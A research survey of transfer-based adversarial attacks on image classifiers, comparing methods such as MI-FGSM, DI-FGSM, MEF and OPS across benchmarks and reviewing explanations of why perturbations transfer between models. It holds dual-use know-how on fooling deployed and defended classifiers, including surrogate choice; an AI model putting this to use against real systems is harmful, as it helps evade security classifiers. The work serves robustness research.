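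## How the methods compare under common test conditions

Two success rates are comparable only if both attacks used the same surrogate, budget, number of steps, images and target models, and computed about the same number of gradients per image. Figures from different papers rarely meet these conditions. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BIM images made on a ResNet-50 misled other ordinary networks 19.6% of the time on average. Li, Guo and colleagues measured 12.2% in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), but they set ε to 8 instead of 16, took 100 steps instead of ten, and used mostly different target models. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

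Two papers can both report results for a "ResNet-50" surrogate but use different models. Wang and colleagues point out that torchvision, a popular software library, now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger augmentation, and that these networks are more robust.

Attack success also depends on how the image is processed afterward. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop their inputs, but Li and colleagues found that published tests often left this step out. Including it lowered BIM's average success rate from 13.8% to 12.2% for images made using ResNet-50. Several studies also test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file can't store. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPEG files before testing them. The two formats aren't equivalent tests because JPEG can change whole-number pixel values that PNG preserves exactly.

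### Gains that disappear against a stronger baseline

Papers usually state how many steps an attack takes, so the number of gradient computations is easy to overlook. An attack that takes ten steps and computes one gradient at each needs ten gradients per image. If it instead averages gradients over 20 random copies of the image at each step, it needs 200, and some of its advantage over the simpler attack may come from the averaging alone.

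Li and colleagues compared three attacks, including variance tuning (the method behind VMI-FGSM), with plain baselines. Each baseline made the same kind of random changes to the image and computed the same number of gradients as its attack, but left out the component that the original paper credited with the improvement. Each baseline transferred better than its attack. This is not so surprising for variance tuning, because its correction term already comes close to plain averaging over nearby points.

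Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, found much the same for input transformations. Later attacks that averaged over several copies of an image had often beaten the diverse-inputs attack when it used only one. When it used as many copies as they did, it beat all the later attacks in the comparison: translation, brightness scaling, Admix and variance tuning. The comparison included no attacks from after 2021, so the result doesn't cover the newer ones that transform an image block by block.

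A method can also look more effective than it is when it is added to a weak baseline attack. Li and colleagues first searched for the best combination of existing techniques, which consisted of random noise, random removal of patches of the perturbation, diverse inputs, shifts, and momentum with a look-ahead. They then added other methods both to plain BIM and to this combination. They used each of ten networks in turn as the surrogate and tested the attacked images on the other nine. All their targets labelled the 5,000 original photographs correctly, so the success rate is 100% minus the accuracy they report.

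| Surrogate | Added method | Success with BIM | Success with the combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of ten | None | 8.4% | 57.6% |
| Average of ten | NAA | 27.4% | 57.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 12.2% | 64.3% |
| ResNet-50 | DRA | 51.5% | 48.9% |

NAA attacks the features in a middle layer that contribute most to the surrogate's decision, and DRA fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack. When tested only with BIM, NAA appears to add 19 points and DRA 39. When added to the combination, NAA doesn't help and DRA makes the attack worse. Some methods still helped, including one that changes how gradients pass through a ResNet's skip connections, which raised the combination's success rate from 64.3% to 68.0%.

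The choice of momentum also made little difference. Replacing the look-ahead from the previous gradient with Nesterov's version or ordinary momentum changed the combination's average by less than 0.1 points, although look-ahead had improved simpler attacks considerably.

Extra computation doesn't explain every advance. The combination and BIM both computed one gradient per step for 100 steps, so the combination's 49-point lead comes from better use of the same number of gradients.

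### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran their untargeted attacks on 1,000 images with ε = 16 and ten steps, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless the method required something else. The eight standard models are ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to each other. The five defences are an adversarially trained model, the denoiser that won the 2017 competition, randomised smoothing (a vote over many noisy copies of the image) and two systems that try to clean the image before classifying it. One of these two systems, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, a type of network also used in many image generators.

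The averages below leave out the white-box result on ResNet-50, which the published averages include. The benchmark adds momentum to input-transformation attacks by default, so the attack listed as DIM in its tables is M-DI-FGSM.

| Attack | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Seven standard targets | Five defences | All 12 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 11.9% | 40.0% | 28.5% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
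| BIM | 7.5% | 39.7% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 40.6% | 34.3% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| M-DI-FGSM | 27.5% | 41.4% | 50.9% | 38.1% | 45.6% |

The methods rank in the same order as in the original experiments of 2017 and 2018. FGSM beats BIM on all 12 targets. Adding momentum to BIM puts it ahead of FGSM, and adding diverse inputs gains about another 12 points.

The gains depend on the type of target. Momentum adds 20 points to BIM's average on the three convolutional networks but only 10 on the four transformers. Diverse inputs then add another 15 points on the convolutional networks and 18 on the transformers. This is useful evidence for input diversity, since its gain carries over to networks with a very different design. Even so, M-DI-FGSM misled ViT, a standard vision transformer, on little more than a quarter of the images.

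Which attack ranks higher can also depend on the proportion of defences among the targets. The translation-invariant method, TIM, averages 31.1% on the seven standard targets, below MI-FGSM's 34.3%, but on the five defences it averages 37.7%, above MI-FGSM's 31.5%.

Using a single surrogate also limits the comparison, because a ranking based on ResNet-50 may not hold for an attacker who starts from a transformer. When Li and colleagues ran their strong combination from different surrogates, its average success rate ranged from 41.4% with Inception v3 to 67.3% with ViT-B. Transformers were generally better surrogates, and the best attack on one surrogate was not always the best on another.

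### Errors on clean images

The scores on the adversarially trained model are probably so similar because it already mislabels many clean images, and the benchmark counts these errors as successful attacks. Wang and colleagues don't report the model's error rate on clean images, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

Their other results help to narrow it down. The lowest score of any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%. Attacks seldom turn a wrong label into the right one, so the error rate on clean images is probably no higher than about 38%. If c is that error rate, s is the reported score, and no attack corrects a mistake, then the share of correctly labelled images that an attack spoils is

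$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

With c = 38.4%, BIM causes the model to misclassify 2.1% of these images, MI-FGSM 3.6% and M-DI-FGSM 4.9%. If c were smaller, these rates would be higher, reaching the reported scores if the model made no mistakes.

The targeted results suggest that c is fairly high. In a targeted attack, an image that was already mislabelled counts as a success only if its label happens to be the chosen class. L2T, which selects its transformations at each step, produced the chosen class 86.8% of the time on the denoiser but only 0.2% of the time on the adversarially trained model, where its untargeted score is 48.6%. This isn't proof, because targeted attacks are harder in general, but it would be strange if such an effective attack misled the model on nearly half of the images and almost never produced the chosen class.

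Randomised smoothing shows a similar pattern, with 26.2% for BIM and 28.8% for M-DI-FGSM. Such errors probably account for much of the averages for weak attacks. With 1,000 images, a success rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Comparisons between attacks are somewhat more precise because all the attacks used the same images, but a one-point gap is still little evidence that one attack is better than another.

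### What the top scores cost

Among attacks that change only the gradient calculation, MEF has the highest average, at 77.5%. Among input transformations, OPS has the highest, at 91.2%. Without ResNet-50, these averages become 75.7% and 90.4%, still far above that of M-DI-FGSM. However, the attacks need many more gradients. The counts below come from the attacks' published settings for ten steps, except the OPS count, which is an estimate.

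| Attack | Gradients per image | ViT | Adversarially trained model | All 12 targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 14.5% | 40.6% | 33.1% |
| M-DI-FGSM | 10 | 27.5% | 41.4% | 45.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 31.9% | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| PGN | 400 | 50.1% | 49.0% | 68.2% |
| MEF | 200 | 68.4% | 47.6% | 75.7% |
| OPS | about 1,010 | 90.6% | 60.9% | 90.4% |

VMI-FGSM uses 21 times as many gradients as M-DI-FGSM and gains about three points. MEF uses slightly fewer gradients than VMI-FGSM but gains 30 points, so computation alone doesn't determine how the methods rank.

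Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, introduced MEF under the name NCS. At each step the attack draws 20 random points around the current image and tries to increase

$$\mathbb{E}[J] - \lambda\,\sigma(J)$$

where the first term is the average loss over the points and σ(J) is the standard deviation of the loss. A high value means that the loss is high across the whole neighbourhood. Before computing each gradient, the attack also moves the point slightly towards a place where the objective is probably lower, so that the worst spots in the neighbourhood get more attention. RAP searches for such places with additional gradients. Qiu and colleagues instead estimate the direction from gradients saved at the previous two steps, which costs nothing extra. That leaves 20 gradients per step, half as many as PGN.

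The penalty on uneven loss may contribute little. The paper sets λ to α/T, which is about 0.0006 for pixel values from 0 to 1. If the code uses that value, the standard deviation has almost no effect, and most of the gain would have to come from averaging and the choice of points.

The cost of OPS is harder to establish. OPS applies many transformations to many randomly perturbed copies of the image. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) sets out an attack based on it that computes

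$$N_e \times N_p + 1$$

gradients per step, for N_e random perturbations and N_p transformations of each. The test of OPS by Liu, Ye and colleagues with 101 copies per step fits this formula with a product of 100, and ten such steps require 1,010 gradients. Wang and colleagues don't print the number they used, so the true cost in the benchmark may be different.

Much of the OPS score may depend on this large number of copies. In the benchmark, OPS beats SIA, a leading block-wise attack, by almost 22 points on the 12 targets. In Liu and Ye's test, OPS clearly beat SIA with 101 copies but only barely with ten, so an attacker with little computing time would gain almost nothing by choosing OPS over SIA.

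Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation their attacks use. A graph of success against the total number of gradients computed would be more informative than a single number, since the ranking of two attacks can change as they are allowed more computation. Zhao and colleagues ask for a graph of success against the number of steps.

### Newer attacks that don't beat older ones

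Wang and colleagues found that ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM, which dates from 2021, had a lower average score than it did. For input transformations, they compared later attacks with DEM, a 2020 extension of diverse inputs that averages over several copies of the image resized by different amounts. Six of the 15 attacks listed after DEM did worse on the 12 targets. They attribute these results to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong earlier attacks or compared an input transformation with attacks that change only the gradient calculation.

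The criticism is fair, but their comparison is also uneven. Two of the attacks they single out for failing to beat VMI-FGSM are AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign with a smoother function, and AdaMSI-FGM, which adapts the step size and momentum. AI-FGTM uses one gradient per step, while VMI-FGSM uses 21. AI-FGTM is more naturally compared with MI-FGSM, which also does slightly better, averaging 38.3% against AI-FGTM's 36.3% with ResNet-50 included. AdaMSI-FGM averages 39.9%, a small gain over MI-FGSM.

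DEM shows the effect of extra copies more clearly. It averages 65.5% on the 12 targets, 20 points more than M-DI-FGSM with one copy and 12 points more than Admix. Its wider range of resizing may explain part of the gain, but the result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that diverse inputs do very well with several copies.

The benchmark includes methods developed by the researchers who ran it, among them VMI-FGSM, PGN and STM. This is a conflict of interest, especially because their claim about gradient-based attacks relies on comparisons with VMI-FGSM. PGN ranks second in its category and STM is in the top five of its own, but the first places went to MEF and OPS, which come from other groups.

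### Changes to the surrogate

The benchmark has separate categories for attacks that alter the surrogate model and attacks that use several surrogates at once. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate, fools the 12 targets 85.8% of the time on average, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM on an ordinary ResNet-50. It fools the adversarially trained model 70.8% of the time, more than any other attack in the benchmark. Attacks in these categories run MI-FGSM by default, so the fine-tuning probably accounts for most of the difference between DRA and plain MI-FGSM.

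DRA's lead over MI-FGSM is about as large on the defences (51 points) as on the standard targets (54 points). But MI-FGSM is a fairly weak baseline, and in Li and colleagues' test on ordinary networks, DRA reduced the success of an attack that already combined several strong techniques. Testing DRA with a stronger attack on defended models would show whether it still helps there.

Using several surrogates also helped. With four convolutional networks as surrogates, the basic ensemble attack has a published average of 66.8%, but this includes results on the surrogates themselves. On the nine remaining models it averages 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for MI-FGSM from ResNet-50 alone.

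### Inconsistent targeted scores

For targeted attacks, Wang and colleagues raised the number of steps to 300. In their table, L2T scored 53.0% on the 12 targets, even though it wasn't designed for targeted attacks. The Everywhere Attack, which attacks many small regions of the image, scored 36.4%, but they describe it in the text as the best of the input transformations.

In the targeted tests, OPS produced the chosen class 13.0% of the time on ViT but 45.2% of the time on the adversarially trained model, where no other targeted attack in the benchmark exceeded 0.3%. These scores would make more sense if the test counted any wrong label as a success, at least on the defended models. Until someone repeats the test, the scores are weak evidence that OPS can make defended models predict a chosen class.

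### Visibility at the same budget

Two attacks with the same ε can produce perturbations that differ in size and appearance. At ε = 16, changing every pixel value by the full 16 levels gives a mean squared change ten times as large as taking ten steps of 1.6 levels in random directions. Momentum brings the mean squared change closer to the larger value, which may make perturbations easier to see.

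Zhao and colleagues used five metrics to measure how visible the perturbations were. Almost all the transfer attacks scored worse on these metrics than PGD, the baseline, even though every attack had the same per-pixel limit. A user study also found large differences in image quality between attacks. The perturbations were distinctive enough that images from different attacks could be told apart by visual features alone.

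*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) reports that MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM leave easily visible, fine-grained noise in images. In the same comparison, PerC-AL's changes were scored as the least visible, but it transferred worst, and the target models were nearly as accurate on its images as on clean ones. The paper was promoting its own attack, DiffAttack, which edits the image through a diffusion model without the usual per-pixel limit.

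In the 2026 benchmark, DiffAttack has an average success rate of 44.5% on the 12 targets, and M-DI-FGSM 45.6%. These rates are about equal, but an attacker who wanted to avoid notice might well prefer DiffAttack. To compare them fairly, researchers could adjust each attack until people rated the images as equally altered, then measure transfer. For attacks with a per-pixel limit, this would mean giving the more visible ones a smaller ε, which would probably reduce some of the gains in the tables above.

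## Why separately trained models share weaknesses

When an image made to mislead model A also misleads model B, the shared weakness this suggests can take several forms. The two models may have similar input gradients, so that the same small changes raise both losses. Their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, may lie in similar places around the image. Or both may rely on the same features of the data, patterns that help predict the class of new photographs.

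Szegedy and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes. The results ruled out the possibility that attacks transferred between these networks only because B mislabels an image after almost any change.

### An image with two values

An attack can fail to transfer between two models with identical gradients if their decision boundaries are in very different places. Suppose an image has only two values, u and v, and models A and B each label it "cat" if their score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A's score is u + v and B's is u + v + 10, so their gradients are the same. An attacker who starts from the cat image (1, 1) and lowers both values by 2 takes A's score from 2 to −2, so A now labels the image "dog". B's score falls from 12 to 8, so B still labels it "cat".

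Models can also share a boundary even when no common feature of the data explains it. Suppose every cat has u = 1 and every dog has u = −1, while v is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, unrelated to the class. If both models use the score u + 5v and label positive scores as cats, both label every clean image correctly. An attack that lowers both values of the cat (1, 0) by 0.25 reduces the score from 1 to −0.5, so both models mislabel it. Most of that drop comes from v. Both models might be sensitive to v because of a quirk in their shared architecture or training procedure. A model with the score u − 5v would be just as accurate on clean images, but the same attack would raise its score to 2.

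### How alignment limits the loss on B

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two models' input gradients at the same image:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}$$

If an attacker moves the image a small distance r along A's gradient, the linear approximation gives an increase of

$$r\,\lVert g_B\rVert \cos\theta$$

in B's loss. No change of that length can raise the linearised loss by more than r‖g_B‖, so the alignment is the fraction of the white-box gain that the attacker gets on B. For example, let g_A = (3, 1) and g_B = (1, 3), which gives a cosine of 0.6. With r = 1, the attack raises A's loss by 3.16 and B's by 1.90. An attack along B's own gradient would have raised B's loss by 3.16.

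Attacks that use only the signs of the gradient behave a little differently. Both gradients in the example have two positive entries, so FGSM on A with ε = 1 raises B's loss by 4, the most possible at that ε. If g_A were (3, −1), its cosine with g_B would be 0, but FGSM on A would lower B's loss by 2. With a per-pixel limit, the signs need to match at the pixel values that affect B's loss most.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, also linearised the loss and identified three influences on transfer: the size of the target's input gradients, how closely the surrogate's gradients align with them, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. They tested models ranging from logistic regression to convolutional networks on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. Attacks transferred better from surrogates that were better aligned with the target,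 and from simpler surrogates, which tend to have a more stable loss.

Transfer is imperfect evidence of a shared weakness because it also depends on the size of the target's gradients. Doubling g_B doubles the increase in B's loss without changing the alignment. An attack may therefore have a high success rate because the target is very sensitive, even if it has little in common with the surrogate. This could explain part of the asymmetry that Wu and Zhu found between VGG-13 and DenseNet-121, since the two models' gradients can differ in size even though alignment is the same in both directions.

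In 2016, Liu, Chen and colleagues found cosines close to zero between the gradients of all their ImageNet networks, even though untargeted adversarial images transferred well. But two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. At a cosine of 0.05, a step along model A's gradient would still raise model B's loss about 19 times as much as a typical random step. Near-zero cosines therefore rule out nearly identical gradients, but the gradients could still share a small common part, which would fit Wu and Zhu's results with averaged gradients.

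### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues base their explanation of transfer on two premises. The first is that deep networks are close to linear around ordinary images, since many of their units are linear over wide ranges. The second is that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions. If both are true, separately trained networks behave like linear classifiers with similar weights, and a perturbation that fools one will also fool the others. As Wiyatno and colleagues explain in their review, whether a perturbation transfers then depends mainly on its direction. Adversarial examples would fill broad connected regions rather than rare isolated pockets.

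There is good evidence for the first premise. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) restricted PGD to a randomly chosen subspace V of the input space X. Success depended almost entirely on the single quantity

$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{\dim V}{\dim X}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

where p is the type of limit on the perturbation. For a limit on Euclidean length, p and q are both 2. An attacker confined to a hundredth of the dimensions then needs ten times the budget, because a random subspace of that size contains only about a tenth of the gradient's length. The formula comes from a linear classifier with two classes, and it fitted all the image classifiers tested closely.

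That experiment attacks one network at a time, so it doesn't test the second premise. The near-zero cosines count against a strong version of that premise, since two networks that had learned almost the same linear function would have almost the same gradient. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why separate training runs would produce similar functions.

### Distances between decision boundaries

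Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to each model's decision boundary, which is how far a test input had to move in a chosen direction before the model changed its label. They tested logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network on handwritten digits and Android malware. The directions led towards the nearest test input of another class, an adversarial example, or a random point with a different label.

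For most pairs of models, the gap between their decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary, even in random directions. An attack that goes well past one model's boundary will therefore usually cross the other's too. This fits Biggio and colleagues' advice to continue past the point where the label flips.

Adversarial training moved the boundary surprisingly little. In the adversarial direction, the average gap between two neural networks' boundaries was 0.32 when neither had a defence and 0.63 when the target was adversarially trained. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 from the original input, so a perturbation of Euclidean length 2.3 would typically cross both boundaries. The attacks had length 5, which for a 28 × 28 digit means a typical change of 0.18 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. With perturbations this large, boundaries need only be roughly alike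 for attacks to transfer.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular directions mislead a model. Suppose the attacker needs only a fraction α of the loss increase that the gradient direction can give. Then, under the linear approximation, at most

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor$$

perpendicular directions of the same length will do, provided the input has that many dimensions. The reason is that the squared components of a gradient along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length. They found about 44 such directions per image on a fully connected network, of which about 25 also misled a second, deeper one. Between two convolutional networks, the figures were 15 and 2. These numbers don't mean that the fully connected networks had 25 separate weaknesses in common. All the directions lean towards a single gradient, and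 their number grows with the square of the budget. With five times the budget it needs, an attack has 25 directions to choose from.

In their most informative test, they shifted every 3 in MNIST towards the average 7, and every 7 towards the average 3, by a Euclidean length of 4. This required no surrogate model.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
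| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shift leaves a faint trace of the other digit in some images, but people can still read them easily. Since the attack depends only on the data, the models' shared sensitivity must come from the data, though the convolutional network is less sensitive.

Two accurate models can have different weaknesses if they rely on different clues. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by modifying two centre pixels in the same task, so that the pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel is informative without the other, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and classify perfectly. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, small perturbations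 still misled each model, but they didn't transfer to the other.

### Learning from wrongly labelled images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs are full of clues that help classification but that people can't see. For two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if

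$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0$$

and robust if it stays useful after the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying clean images, but an attacker can erase or reverse its link to the label. Standard training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. If non-robust features are properties of the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that alters those features will mislead all of the networks.

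To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, they built a training set that looks wrongly labelled:

1. Train network A on ordinary images.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training image and run a targeted attack, so that A predicts the chosen class.
3. Label the altered image with the chosen class. A person sees a cat labelled "deer".
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

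The chosen class was either random or followed a fixed rule that, for example, assigned all cats to the same other class. The table gives accuracy on clean test images from CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random wrong class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
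| Adversarial images, wrong class by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the labels follow a fixed rule. A network that relied on what people see would learn to call every cat a deer, and would get nearly every clean image wrong. The new network reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something about real deer from perturbations added to pictures of cats.

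The new network learned from perturbations made on A, so the result shows that another network can learn the patterns A uses, but not that a network trained on ordinary photographs would learn them. It therefore doesn't yet explain transfer. To test the connection, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to mislead a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most often misled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained on ordinary images instead. This is consistent with shared features causing transfer, but five architectures is a small sample, and general similarity to ResNet-50 could produce the same ranking.

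### Leaked features and private bugs

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several published replies, pointed out that a perturbation might also add a faint trace of features that people can see. With random wrong labels, visible features start out unrelated to the label, so even a faint trace could teach the new network something. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the altered CIFAR-10 images and got 23.5% on clean images. He compares this with a total of 88%, but that matches Ilyas and colleagues' figure for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%, so leakage could account for more of the result than his comparison suggests. Under the fixed rule, the same test gave 6.8%, below chance, because the visible features pointed to the wrong class, as intended. Leakage therefore can't explain the 43.7%.

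Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that work on one network only. He attacked a ResNet-18, A, while keeping ten other ResNet-18s, B₁ to B₁₀, correct. With t for the chosen class and y for the true one, the attack lowers

$$J_A(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_{B_i}(x', y)$$

He then tested the images on a newly trained ResNet-18 and repeated the wrong-label experiment with a fixed rule. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on the altered images and tested on clean ones.

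| Limit and attack | Success on A | Success on a new network | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per pixel, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Per pixel, Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Euclidean, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Euclidean, Nakkiran's attack | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

Network A evidently has many weaknesses of its own, which an attacker can exploit almost every time without misleading other networks. The link between the last two columns matters more for transfer, because removing whatever misleads other networks also removed whatever helped a new network to learn. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) welcomed this in *Discussion and Author Responses* as stronger evidence that useful features cause transfer, and said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026)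 keeps the distinction and uses the name "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

Nakkiran's second example shows that networks can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile clues. The task is to tell all-black from all-white images, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Some classifiers withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, but a ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer after perturbations of only 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. Nakkiran didn't test whether these perturbations transfer. Two networks that memorise the same wrong labels might develop the same weakness, in which case transfer between them would come from shared errors in the data.

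Eric Wallace raised another objection, that the new network may simply be copying A, as happens when one network trains on another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that it can't be copying A's weights, because the experiment also works when the new network has a different architecture. They added that if it copies A's features instead, those features must still be useful on clean images, or the new network would classify those images poorly.

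### The same photographs, a different training task

If non-robust features are part of the photographs, we might expect any good method of learning from those photographs to use them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, which matches different views of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove noise.

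One study rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images in two versions. Each rebuilt image starts as an unrelated picture and is changed until it produces nearly the same internal response in a trained network as the original image does. Using a robust network gives a version with robust features, and using a standard network gives one with mostly non-robust features. The study trained models on both versions with four methods, including ordinary supervised training. It then fitted a linear classifier on top of each model and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with ordinary images. The lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features.

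Attacks transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception v3 when all three had been trained with labels. They transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s trained on the same photographs.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method and not "real" features. Their definition of "real" is demanding because it requires a feature to work for every training method. A pattern that helps only when a network learns from labels would fail that test, but it could still explain why attacks transfer between classifiers, nearly all of which learn from labels. The results therefore narrow Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of transfer more than they refute it. The features that networks share depend on the training task as well as the photographs.

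### Slightly robust surrogates

If transfer depends on common features, an attacker should benefit from a surrogate that doesn't rely on the most fragile and model-specific patterns. Training on very small adversarial perturbations might produce such a surrogate. In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet tests, untargeted attacks from surrogates trained this way transferred much better than attacks from standard ones.

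But the same training may also smooth the surrogate's loss, and Demontis and colleagues would expect that alone to improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues' SAM surrogates did nearly as well on ImageNet and better on CIFAR-10 without training on any adversarial images, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to robust features in particular. Researchers could learn more by measuring how closely the gradients of both kinds of surrogate align with those of the same target models.

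More robust surrogates don't always transfer better. Berdibekov's adversarially trained surrogates transferred poorly to an ordinary network. *Defense That Attacks*, which recommends robust surrogates to attackers, adversarially trained 36 architectures in the same way, but one of its main comparisons uses only adversarially trained targets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) may explain the difference. It compared which parts of the input pairs of classifiers are sensitive to. The similarity was close to zero if either model was a standard one, but consistently positive between adversarially trained models, even across architectures. Transfer was also weak except between two adversarially trained models. Among those, plain PGD did about as well as OPS, the best input-transformation attack in the 2026 benchmark.

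The features account could explain this result. Adversarial training rules out many of the clues that a standard network can use, so robust networks have fewer left and are more likely to use the same ones. But the robust networks were also all trained in a similar way, which could make them alike for other reasons.

### Interference between features

Researchers have more recently looked for the cause inside the networks. In this work, a feature is a concept that a network represents as a direction in its activation space. A network that represents more features than this space has dimensions can't make all their directions perpendicular, so evidence for one feature also changes the readings for others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and the unwanted effect interference.

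For example, suppose a network represents five classes in two dimensions, with their directions 72° apart in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The reading for each class is its own evidence plus the sum of every other class's evidence times the cosine of the angle between the two classes. An image has evidence 1.0 for class 1 and 0.8 for class 2. The readings are about 1.25 for class 1 and 1.11 for class 2, so the network correctly predicts class 1. An attacker then adds 0.2 of evidence for class 3. Class 3's direction is 72° from class 2's and 144° from class 1's, so the reading for class 1 falls to about 1.09 and the reading for class 2 rises to about 1.17. The network now predicts class 2, even though the evidence for classes 1 and 2 hasn't changed.

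A second network has the same arrangement, except that classes 3 and 5 have swapped places, so class 3 lies next to class 1. This network also labels the original image correctly, but the same attack changes its readings to 1.31 and 0.95, which increases its confidence in the correct class. Whether the attack transfers depends on how each network happens to arrange its classes.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea with small networks of the same kind. Each input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to output the class with the most evidence. A narrow middle layer forced the classes to share dimensions. The perturbations that PGD found closely matched those predicted from how the class directions were arranged, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the middle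 layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The next experiment varied how often evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. The networks tended to arrange their directions in ways that limited interference between classes that often appeared together. The table shows how well attacks transferred between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, with seven classes in two dimensions.

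| Training data | Arrangement across networks | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classes occur independently | Varies widely | 5% |
| Classes occur in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Each class tends to occur with its neighbours in a ring | Nearly identical | 98% |

This is the most direct causal evidence for any of these accounts, because changing the data changed transfer, but it comes from a very simple task. Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack from one class to another also raised or lowered the scores of unrelated classes, roughly as the arrangement of class directions predicted. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. High correlations are less surprising in two dimensions,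 where an attack can move the representation in only a few directions. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the correlation to 0.79 by making the network use fewer of its dimensions.

The arrangements were similar across vision transformers with different starting weights, which would favour transfer. But Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer only on the artificial task, so the link between arrangement and transfer in image classifiers is still an inference. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

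In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. For ResNet-18, they measured superposition indirectly by training sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's activations from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on more robust networks, and Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition. They list transfer among the phenomena that superposition could explain, but their main experiments do not test it.

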